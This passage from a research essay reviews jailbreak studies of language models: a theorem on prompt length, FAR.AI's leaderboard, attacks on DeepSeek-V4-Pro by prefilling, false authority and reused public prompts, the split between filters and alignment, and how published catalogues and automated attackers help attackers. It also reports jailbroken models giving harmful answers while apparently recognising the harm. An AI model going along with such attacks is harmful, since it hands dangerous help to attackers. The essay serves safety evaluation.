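A simplified version uses only Bayes' rule. The unit of evidence is the nat, and a sentence worth 0.5 nats multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million. After 10 such sentences, the odds are still about 1 to 6,700. After 28 they are roughly even. To reach 99 to 1, the prompt needs

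*n* = [ ln 99 + ln 999,999 ] / 0.5 ≈ (4.6 + 13.8) / 0.5 ≈ 37 sentences.

If more safety training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about 14 more sentences (ln 1,000 / 0.5). The required prompt length grows with the logarithm of the component's rarity, so even a large reduction in bad behaviour adds little to the prompt.

Reducing the evidence in each sentence would help the defender much more than making the bad component rarer. At 0.25 nats per sentence, the prompt would need 74 sentences. Training would have to cut the bad component's weight by a factor of about 100 million to have the same effect.

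Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, using character traits such as agreeableness. They estimated that about three sentences would reverse the trait, which was close to what they observed. They also found *β* was about five times larger in the aligned model than in its base version. From this they conjecture that alignment makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. In the worked example, training that cut the weight a thousandfold and raised the evidence per sentence fivefold would shorten the prompt from 37 sentences to 11.

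The theorem applies to real jailbreaks only to the extent that its assumptions hold, and a model need not divide into two components that stay so distinct. If the first sentence supplied 0.5 nats and each later one 10% less than the one before, the total would never exceed 5 nats and the odds would never get better than about 1 to 6,700, however long the prompt. The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour with a probability of exactly zero.

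Readers have sometimes taken the result to be stronger than it is. In the comments on an online essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, one reader cited the theorem as proof that a suitable prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. The theorem says that a prompt can lower the model's average score to roughly the level of its bad component, which may not give a harmful answer every time.

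Another commenter raised what is probably the most important objection for estimating how hard a model is to jailbreak. The theorem shows that a jailbreak prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it easily. A password-protected system also has an input that defeats it, the password, and is secure because the password is too hard to find. The proof takes the prompt from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly in their experiments. An attacker who can make such a copy might as well use it directly instead of jailbreaking the original. Against a closed model, the attacker would have to hope that a prompt from some other model's copy transferred.

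The theorem also doesn't cover filters, because it concerns a fixed model and the text it generates. The closest case in the paper is a system that generates several answers and returns the best behaved. In the worked example, choosing from 1,000 answers would add about 14 sentences to the prompt an attacker needs, as much as making the bad component a thousand times rarer. But filters and account bans can stop an attack outright, and the developer can retrain the model between attempts. The theorem gives a good reason not to assume that rare harmful answers are unreachable, but how hard they are to reach has to be measured.

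### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: perfect refusals and three working attacks

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, is a recent example of a model that refuses plain requests but fails under attack. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the model the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated, about eight months behind the frontier. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on its safeguards on 11 May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine work with FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI systems for security flaws.

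They sent the model harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every one when asked directly. They then tried three attack strategies that required no machine learning expertise. They used DeepSeek's official API throughout, so they never had to run the model themselves.

| Attack | Access needed | Attacker's time | Success rate |
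|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 | User prompt | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User prompt and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled start of the answer | User prompt, system message and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

These rates are averages across the domains, and no attack's rate fell below 98% in any domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacker did not have to accept much worse answers.

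The second and third attacks fit the explanations above. A false claim of authority creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe. A prefilled answer bypasses the opening words, where shallow alignment has most of its effect.

The first attack is in some ways the most worrying, although it took the least work. Struppek and colleagues reused, word for word, a prompt that someone had shared on social media as a jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Any update that DeepSeek made to its safety training between the two models failed to stop an attack that was already public.

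This model would have had a perfect score on a benchmark of plain harmful requests. Such benchmarks measure whether a model refuses when nobody is trying to trick it. That matters for ordinary users, but it gives almost no information about how hard the model is to jailbreak.

### Weak alignment or a limit of alignment?

Defenders of alignment can reply that the test shows DeepSeek aligned its model badly. A developer that leaves a public jailbreak working in its next model has probably not trained hard against jailbreaks, so its failure is weak evidence of what a more determined developer could achieve. Less than three months later, FAR.AI tested four other leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Not every current system, then, is as easy to jailbreak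 as DeepSeek's. But Fable 5 also has external classifiers, so its result cannot show how much of the resistance came from alignment.

The reply also needs an independent measure of how well a developer has aligned its model. Without one, defenders can dismiss every jailbroken model as weakly aligned, and no result can settle the argument. Experiments that change how a single model is trained are more useful, and several have tested ways to make alignment deeper.

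Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on artificial examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Attacks that prefilled the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The model also became more resistant to attacks it had not been trained on. The success rate of an optimisation attack fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another, and that of a sampling attack fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model was almost as useful as before on ordinary requests, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety.

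*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) achieved a similar effect by organising preference training into stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the resulting models suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard training, and they resisted prefilling better. The result suggests that shallowness comes partly from how developers train models and is not built into alignment.

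Other fixes have worked unevenly. Bach and colleagues penalised the tokens that the base model still preferred to the aligned one, and tested the method with long prefilled openings:

| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The method nearly eliminated the problem in one model and only halved it in another. Lyu and colleagues think depth is the wrong target in any case. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. The model could switch to the harmful answer even after a long refusal, because models tend to continue the most recent text. They propose training a model to recover from harmful text anywhere in its answer. Their first version of this training improved resistance to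 insertion and remained competitive against prefilling and several common jailbreaks.

DeepSeek's later model gives some support to both sides. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but did not control, found the August version substantially safer than the April one. But adaptive jailbreaks still lowered the August version's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Adding guardrails improved its robustness by 18 to 47 points, so the model still needed them for much of its protection.

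### Whether jailbreaks reveal misaligned values

The essay that prompted the discussion of Wolf and colleagues' theorem makes the more ambitious argument that jailbreaks reveal inner misalignment. Inner misalignment means that training has given a model an objective other than the intended one, and that the two objectives lead to the same behaviour only in familiar conditions.

The essay focuses on plainly harmful requests, such as how to make a nerve agent. Developers have every reason to teach models to refuse these, and no one rewards a model for helping. The rule against causing serious harm is also simple and very common in human writing. The essay argues that if models absorbed human values easily, they should have absorbed this one. Yet models have often answered such requests when they were translated or placed inside a data file. The essay concludes that models learned narrow substitutes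 for the rule, which match it on training examples but fail elsewhere. It presents this as evidence against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will converge on human values without much difficulty.

One critic in the comments objects that this argument treats a language model as a single agent. A model can simulate many characters, and some jailbreaks replace the usual assistant with another character. The assistant might have good values even though its replacement does not. The essay's author accepts much of this but replies that users are exposed to the whole model. The assistant's good values offer limited protection if a stranger can replace it with a few paragraphs of text.

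Critics also point out that a model that falls for a jailbreak may be gullible rather than malicious, because many jailbreaks invent circumstances in which helping would be the right thing to do. Responding to moral reasons might even be a sign that the model has learned some morality. This defence does not apply to strings of apparent nonsense or encoded requests, which contain no false story.

The essay replies that models apparently recognise the harm even while jailbroken, and there is some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues found that models often worked out the real request and answered it anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found signs of recognition inside models that were already giving harmful answers. It inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn and read the model's internal state at those points. The signal that the text was harmful became clearer the further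 the answer had gone.

But neither experiment measured what the models valued, and recognising harm is different from caring about it. Shallow alignment could produce the same pattern without any rival objective. If training connected recognising harm to refusal only at the start of an answer, a model might represent the harm accurately throughout and still continue. Kirch and colleagues' results also make a single explanation unlikely. An encoded request, a false story and a change of character may succeed for different reasons, and only some of those reasons would be evidence about the model's values.

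## How large the advantage of well-guarded models is, and where it comes from

Since 2025, several teams have measured how much harder the best-guarded models in public use are to jailbreak than the rest, and in most domains the gap is wide. Supporters of safety alignment predict a wide gap, while critics who think safeguards only inconvenience attackers predict little or none. Supporters also expect much of the gap to remain without the filters, but evidence about this is much scarcer because developers seldom let outsiders switch them off.

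### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

The most direct measurement is FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues used it to compare Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They sent every request through the developer's API, so they tested all of each developer's safeguards at once.

The 360 harmful requests were split evenly across five domains. Half asked for specific technical content with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were less technical but plainly malicious. Without a jailbreak, all four models looked safe. The team tried each request ten times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful, yet Grok 4.5 failed on only 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Fable 5 on none.

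The team then attacked the models with combinations of its 67 building blocks, most of which came from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Running all of them on every request would have cost too much, so each attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The team ran only the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as universal for that model and domain if it reached the 75% threshold.

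| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. Expertise mostly helped by exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. Across the domains of the two vulnerable models, expert attacks nearly always did well where random attacks did (a rank correlation of 0.93). Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks, so the two companies' lead was not limited to one release.

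The averages for Grok and Gemini are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, but has to confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to find and confirm a first universal jailbreak in each domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Above $14,200 |
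| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Above $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Above $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Above $14,200 |

On these figures, the two strongest models have a robustness advantage over Grok 4.5 of at least 139 in chemistry and at least 69 in cyber. Their advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro is at least 46 in chemistry and at least 24 in cyber. The test shows no advantage either way in biology, because random search failed against all four models.

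The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, and it is the same for every model and domain where the team found no universal jailbreak of this kind. It reflects how much the team searched more than how strong the safeguards are. If such a jailbreak exists, the team is 95% confident that an attacker using its tools would have to spend at least that much to find it, so the true advantage could be far larger.

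Comparing the share of attacks that are universal, instead of dollar figures, gives a more cautious minimum for the gap. About one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5. None of 1,000 was universal against Fable 5, which implies, with the same 95% confidence, a rate below about one in 330, so the gap is at least twentyfold. The dollar figures also depend on the estimation method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber domain, where the stricter estimate is $206. But the models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

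Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 combinations of known techniques, which counts against the idea that blocking techniques one by one still leaves a model vulnerable to combinations of them. However, all the attacks were static. The leaderboard doesn't yet include adaptive attacks, which take more resources to run but can succeed against strong models where static ones stop making progress.

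A comparison of two Grok models suggests one way developers may build such resistance. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks or more, and random search found more against it overall. Better general alignment should have helped in several domains, so the improvement in biology more likely came from a safeguard aimed specifically at that domain.

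### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures resistance to jailbreaks in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. To meet the institute's standard, the attack must reliably extract forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model with no safeguards would provide.

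The expert took ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known vulnerability. The later one took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack. The time required rose roughly fortyfold in six months, although this figure comes from a single pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended domains.

Davies, a member of the institute's red team, has said that among the latest models, one developer's might take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's about five hours, a tenfold advantage. Davies also described a wider gap within a single model, which took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. How well a model resists can therefore depend more on the subject than on the company. Hobbyists can post a jailbreak on the day a model comes out while professional testers describe the same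 model as hard to break, perhaps partly because the two groups are attacking different domains.

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, while FAR.AI found none in two of its four. These results are compatible because the institute's experts invent and revise attacks, whereas FAR.AI's leaderboard recombines existing techniques. So $14,200 is not the minimum cost for a skilled attacker. Seven hours of work would cost $3,500 even at a hypothetical $500 an hour, though the 2026 models may well take longer than the system that took seven hours. The institute (2026) has since announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left that method out of the leaderboard because it is adaptive.

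### Whether better models are simply harder to fool

More capable models might be better at noticing tricks, which could explain the gap without any difference in safeguards. To check this, the institute used data from a public contest, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's resistance to these attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

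Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). The correlation was about 0.3, so the more capable models tended to do slightly better. One science test is a crude measure of capability, and attacks on agents differ somewhat from attempts to get dangerous information from a chatbot. But *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, which includes a jailbreak test, also found that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring better security, and Li and colleagues found no general relationship between size and resistance in open-weight models.

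Capability can even help the attacker. A strong model may understand a language or an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it cannot read, which lets the attacker hold a conversation the monitor can't follow. This is also mismatched generalisation, but here the mismatch is between the model and its monitor.

The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much developers invest in building, testing and deploying defences. That counts against the view that safeguards make no real difference. But the investment goes into filters as well as training, so the finding doesn't show that alignment is responsible for the robustness.

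### Later tests and other countries' models

Large differences between models have persisted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a November 2026 contest in which people attacked 24 anonymised models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest, which is a 38-fold difference. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 attempts per success against Terra and about nine against Nemotron.

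Gray Swan also runs its own set of jailbreaks on new releases. For biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%. The difference between the two companies looks much smaller here than on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but the attacks, the models and the definition of success all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that Google has been catching up.

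*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model was fully resistant. This doesn't refute FAR.AI's result, because a technique can get some harmful answers without being universal. But biology was the domain in which all four models FAR.AI tested held up against random search. Most of FAR.AI's attacks put the whole request in one message, with at most a scripted follow-up, and longer conversations may get past defences that stop such attacks.

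The widest reported gap in success rates is between American and Chinese models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared the two groups in 2025. According to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

More recently, CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports that it helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without objecting, so no jailbreak was needed. But K3 was also less capable, and an attacker who chose it for its lack of safeguards would have given up a good deal of ability. It scored 32.2% on a benchmark of writing software exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

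### Why testing a hosted model cannot isolate alignment

Suppose a filter lets through a share *f* of attacks, and the model gives a harmful answer to a share *m* of those. Then

attack success rate = *f* × *m*.

A tester who measures a rate of 1% from outside cannot tell how much of the protection came from the filter and how much from the model. The filter may have let every attack through to a model that answered 1% of them (*f* = 1, *m* = 0.01), or it may have blocked 99% of attacks before they reached a model that always complied (*f* = 0.01, *m* = 1). Each layer may also have stopped 90% of the attacks that reached it (*f* = *m* = 0.1).

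The number of attempts an attacker needs also multiplies. Suppose one attack in 100 gets past the filter, one in 100 gets past the model, and the two are independent. The attacker then needs about 10,000 attempts on average, but only about 100 if either layer is removed. Because each layer multiplies the attempts needed by 100, no particular percentage of the 10,000 can be attributed to alignment.

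In practice, the layers are seldom independent. A disguise strong enough to hide a request from the filter may also confuse the model, making the combined protection stronger than the multiplication implies. But a convincing false story may get past both, and then the second layer adds little.

The two strongest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard both have several layers of protection. OpenAI says it defends against cyber abuse with trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, and that for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's filters about two weeks before FAR.AI tested it. F5 (2026), a security company, reports that access to the suspended model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which sends suspicious coding requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of tests this blocks the technique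 that led to the suspension, but that it also flags some legitimate requests.

Comparisons between hosted and downloaded models are even harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran model weights on its own machines instead of using the vendors' interfaces. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the American models as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. Only gpt-oss has public weights, so CAISI couldn't have run the others this way unless their developers gave it special access. The 94% and 8% may therefore compare DeepSeek's models alone with American models plus their filters. Some of that gap probably comes from training, but we can't tell how much from these two percentages.

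Some evaluators deliberately measure the effects of alignment and filters together. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' interfaces and runs open-weight models locally without filters, because a motivated attacker would use them that way. This is a sensible way to estimate risk, but it favours proprietary models in a comparison of alignment because their filters raise their scores.

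### What filters stop on their own

Most published jailbreaks were designed for models without filters, and filters catch a lot of them. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested attacks against a full pipeline, with one filter before the model and another after it. Nearly every technique they tried could be detected by at least one safety filter. They conclude that earlier studies may have overstated how well these attacks work in practice. Detection by at least one filter is a generous standard, because a developer runs a particular filter, not all the available ones. Xin and colleagues also found that the filters still needed to better balance catching attacks with leaving harmless requests alone.

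FAR.AI's data contain a further clue. Before using any jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues recorded how often each developer's system rejected a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. These are the averages over their two sets of requests:

| Rejected before an answer | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
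| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 rejected most requests this way, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. This suggests that their biology filters protected them there, and that their training was not enough to protect them in other domains. A partial filter seems to have helped little, since Grok rejected 39% of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was its easiest domain to break.

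GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain this way. Its system rejected almost no chemical requests and few about explosives before the model answered, but neither random search nor the red-teamer found a universal jailbreak in those domains. The reason may be alignment, later filters on the model's reasoning or finished answer, or both. These figures leave out those later filters. Fable 5's results are even weaker evidence about its alignment, because no plain request reached the model.

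On these figures, filters are the best-supported explanation for the resistance of Gemini and Grok in biology. Alignment's contribution to the larger lead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be anything from small to substantial.

### When a developer switches the filters off

OpenAI has let one outside group test its models with and without some of their safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, all with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

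SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the first version refused only 2.1% of the requests with the biology classifiers off, although earlier OpenAI models tested this way had refused all of them. With full safeguards on, every version refused 100%. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new one refused every request with the classifiers off.

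An outside tester using the ordinary product would have seen perfect refusals throughout, with no sign that the model's own alignment had almost vanished for this task or that it later came back. The weakness could still have mattered, because the model would have done little to stop anyone who got past the classifiers. SecureBio makes the same argument for keeping both layers, and adds that OpenAI may disable the classifiers for trusted users.

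The quick repair suggests that a developer who notices a gap in a model's refusals can close it within about a week. But these requests were not jailbreak attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also refused every plain request, then complied with nearly every disguised one. A model that has just learned to refuse a particular task may not recognise it in other forms.

Testing how well alignment protects against jailbreaks would require the same experiment with attacks added. This looks feasible, at least for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI also turned off its biology filters for tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. If the model still withstood FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks without filters, alignment would account for much of its score.

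Some evidence suggests that training can protect well against disguised requests without much help from filters. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Grok 4.6 on disguised harmful biology tasks, mixed with routine research tasks that a cautious model might refuse by mistake. Grok 4.6 got the best overall score of any model the company had tested. Its behaviour came mainly from the model itself, while input classifiers and system flags had played a larger part in other models.

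LatchBio attributes the result to the model's intelligence, but more safety training seems at least as likely an explanation, because earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done significantly worse. The result shows that good refusals in biology don't require filters. It doesn't establish how hard the model is to jailbreak, because the benchmark uses disguised requests written in advance, and nobody kept adjusting the wording to get past a refusal.

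### What open-weight models show

Open-weight models show the effect of alignment most clearly because testers can run them without filters. Li and colleagues compared families of these models this way and found wide differences in resistance to jailbreaks that size couldn't explain, so training itself seems to give some models an advantage against text-based attacks.

That advantage is much smaller than the one the best hosted systems have. According to Davies' talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that its experts broke open-weight models about as fast as they broke hosted models from less careful developers.

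Filters account for only part of this difference. Someone who has a model's parameters isn't limited to writing prompts and can remove trained refusals with basic, inexpensive techniques. A comparison of open and closed models therefore combines the effect of missing filters with the effect of the attacker's control over the model, and readers who overlook the second will overestimate the importance of filters.

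Adding filters to an open-weight model avoids that problem. When Concordia AI added filters to the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model became substantially more robust. The filters gave it protection that its training had not, though an attacker running a private copy could leave them out.

Hosting a model does not by itself protect it against jailbreaks, either. Struppek and colleagues jailbroke the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro through the company's official interface, where DeepSeek could add any filter it wanted.

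The institute mentions that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data might be a safeguard that survives in a private copy. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. Early evidence suggests that developers can use this method to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability while preserving its useful ones, but it remains unclear how precisely they can do this or how well it works in practice.

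## The case that public catalogues wear down well-guarded models

The wide gaps that testers measured in 2026 may not last. People who worry about public catalogues argue that attackers will gradually catch up, for five reasons. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, nobody else has to discover it. Published techniques accumulate, and attackers can combine them. Automated attackers can try them much faster than people can. A technique that works on one model often works on others. And developers cannot patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so some flaws are permanent.

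There is evidence for each of these claims, but they mostly show that attackers gain from publication. The advantage of well-guarded models shrinks only if attackers gain more against those models than against others.

### What publication saves an attacker

An expert can take hours to find a new jailbreak, while software can rebuild a published one in about half an hour. How well the rebuilt attack works depends partly on how much its inventors published. Fang and colleagues had their agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the official code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. The code added 5 percentage points for one attack built on a simple template and 49 for the most elaborate attack. Keeping the code private therefore still limits how well others can rebuild a published attack, at least when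 the attack is complicated.

*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation needed to turn a paper into a usable attack. A language model extracts the attack's steps and conditions from the paper, and fixed rules turn these into reusable instructions. This took about 33,000 tokens per paper, compared with 3.86 million for Fang and colleagues' agents, which produce full programs. Applying the instructions to a single harmful request took another 70,000 tokens. Publication therefore saves an attacker most of the work of devising an attack, but much less of the work of adapting it to each request.

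The copies also varied in how closely they matched the published results. Across six methods, the average success rate was almost the same as in the original papers (72.7% compared with 72.9%), but one method did 34 percentage points worse than published and another did 37.5 points better.

### Combining published techniques

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the clearest example of how far a modest catalogue can stretch. Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 building blocks from papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 are optional additions such as a persona, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. An attack uses one of the 23, any selection of the additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If all the pieces fitted together,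 the number of possible attacks would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion.

Not all of them do, which leaves hundreds of millions. Each new optional addition that fits with everything else would double the total.

In most cases, Timm and colleagues adapted a published technique instead of copying it, because they expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts. They treat public sources as a supply of mechanisms. Patching one prompt does not necessarily stop a new prompt built on the same idea. (Nor do developers always patch the original, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure against a copied prompt showed.)

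The number of combinations exaggerates the danger, though, because most combinations are no better than their parts. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied 12 simple disguises in all 132 ordered pairs to 520 harmful requests and tested them on three older models. A pair counted as an improvement only if it beat each disguise used alone and both disguises were still recognisable in the final prompt. Most pairs failed this test, often because one disguise spoiled the other. In a small fraction of pairs the disguises reinforced each other, but which pairs these were depended on the model.

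Still, a small fraction of a very large number can be plenty. Eighteen of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that sample is representative, so are at least 1.8 million of the possible attacks. Many would be near-copies of each other, which Timm and colleagues allow for when they estimate costs. They measure the overlap *ρ* between two attacks as the share of their building blocks that the two have in common, leaving out any that every attack contains. If *n* equally good attacks all overlap to the same degree, they are worth

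*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

distinct attacks. Ten attacks with no overlap count as ten, but ten that overlap by half count as only 1.8. This is good news for developers, since one fix may stop a whole cluster of similar attacks.

A long catalogue also helps attackers because they need only one entry that works. Fang and colleagues ran 30 published attacks on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and the average success rate was only 9%. Half of the attacks never worked, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. Someone who knew only one of the attacks would probably have failed, but trying all 30 would have revealed the two that worked more than half the time.

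### What expert knowledge adds

FAR.AI's test also shows how much it helps to know which techniques are effective. Its random and expert attacks used the same building blocks, and both sets covered the 23 core techniques about evenly. They differed in the choice of the other building blocks.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Increase in the share |
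|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 12-fold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 26-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None observed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None observed |

At these rates, an attacker who picked combinations at random would need about 56 attempts to find a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while one using the expert's choices would need two or three. The expert kept returning to a few additions that also raised success rates in the random runs, and left out several that had no effect or lowered them. None of the attacks was tailored to a particular model, so an expert who did tailor them might have done better.

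This suggests that the most useful part of a catalogue may be its information about which attacks work. A bare list of 67 techniques gives an attacker something like FAR.AI's random search, and adding success rates, votes or comments supplies some of the red-teamer's judgement. It is hard to say how much, because only one person chose the expert attacks, and that person probably had far more experience than a forum thread could pass on.

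### Automated attackers

Attackers increasingly use language models to write their jailbreaks, and more capable models are better at it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open-weight models whose safety training the researchers had removed by fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmful examples. These models used four published attack methods and had up to 25 tries at each request.

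An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Against any one target, what mattered was the gap between the two models' scores. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

*δ* = ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)],

and the typical success rate *s* follows

ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

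Suppose a deployed model scores 80% and the best available attacker scores 60%. The formula gives a success rate of about 8%. If someone then releases an open-weight model that also scores 80%, the rate rises to about 31%. A deployed model can therefore become easier to jailbreak when better attackers are released, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers than their scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training and conclude that such training can extend a model's useful life. Developers also keep replacing target models with more capable ones, which lowers the attack success rate again unless attackers improve just as fast.

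Panfilov and colleagues did not vary what the attackers knew about published techniques, so their results do not show how much a catalogue contributes. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment that varied this knowledge. AI agents wrote, tested and tried to improve attack algorithms. Some started with working code and results for 33 published methods, others with just one older method and access to the internet. Each attack was scored by its loss, which approaches zero as the attack gets closer to forcing the target to produce a chosen text.

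| Agent | Best loss with one published method | Best loss with 33 published methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

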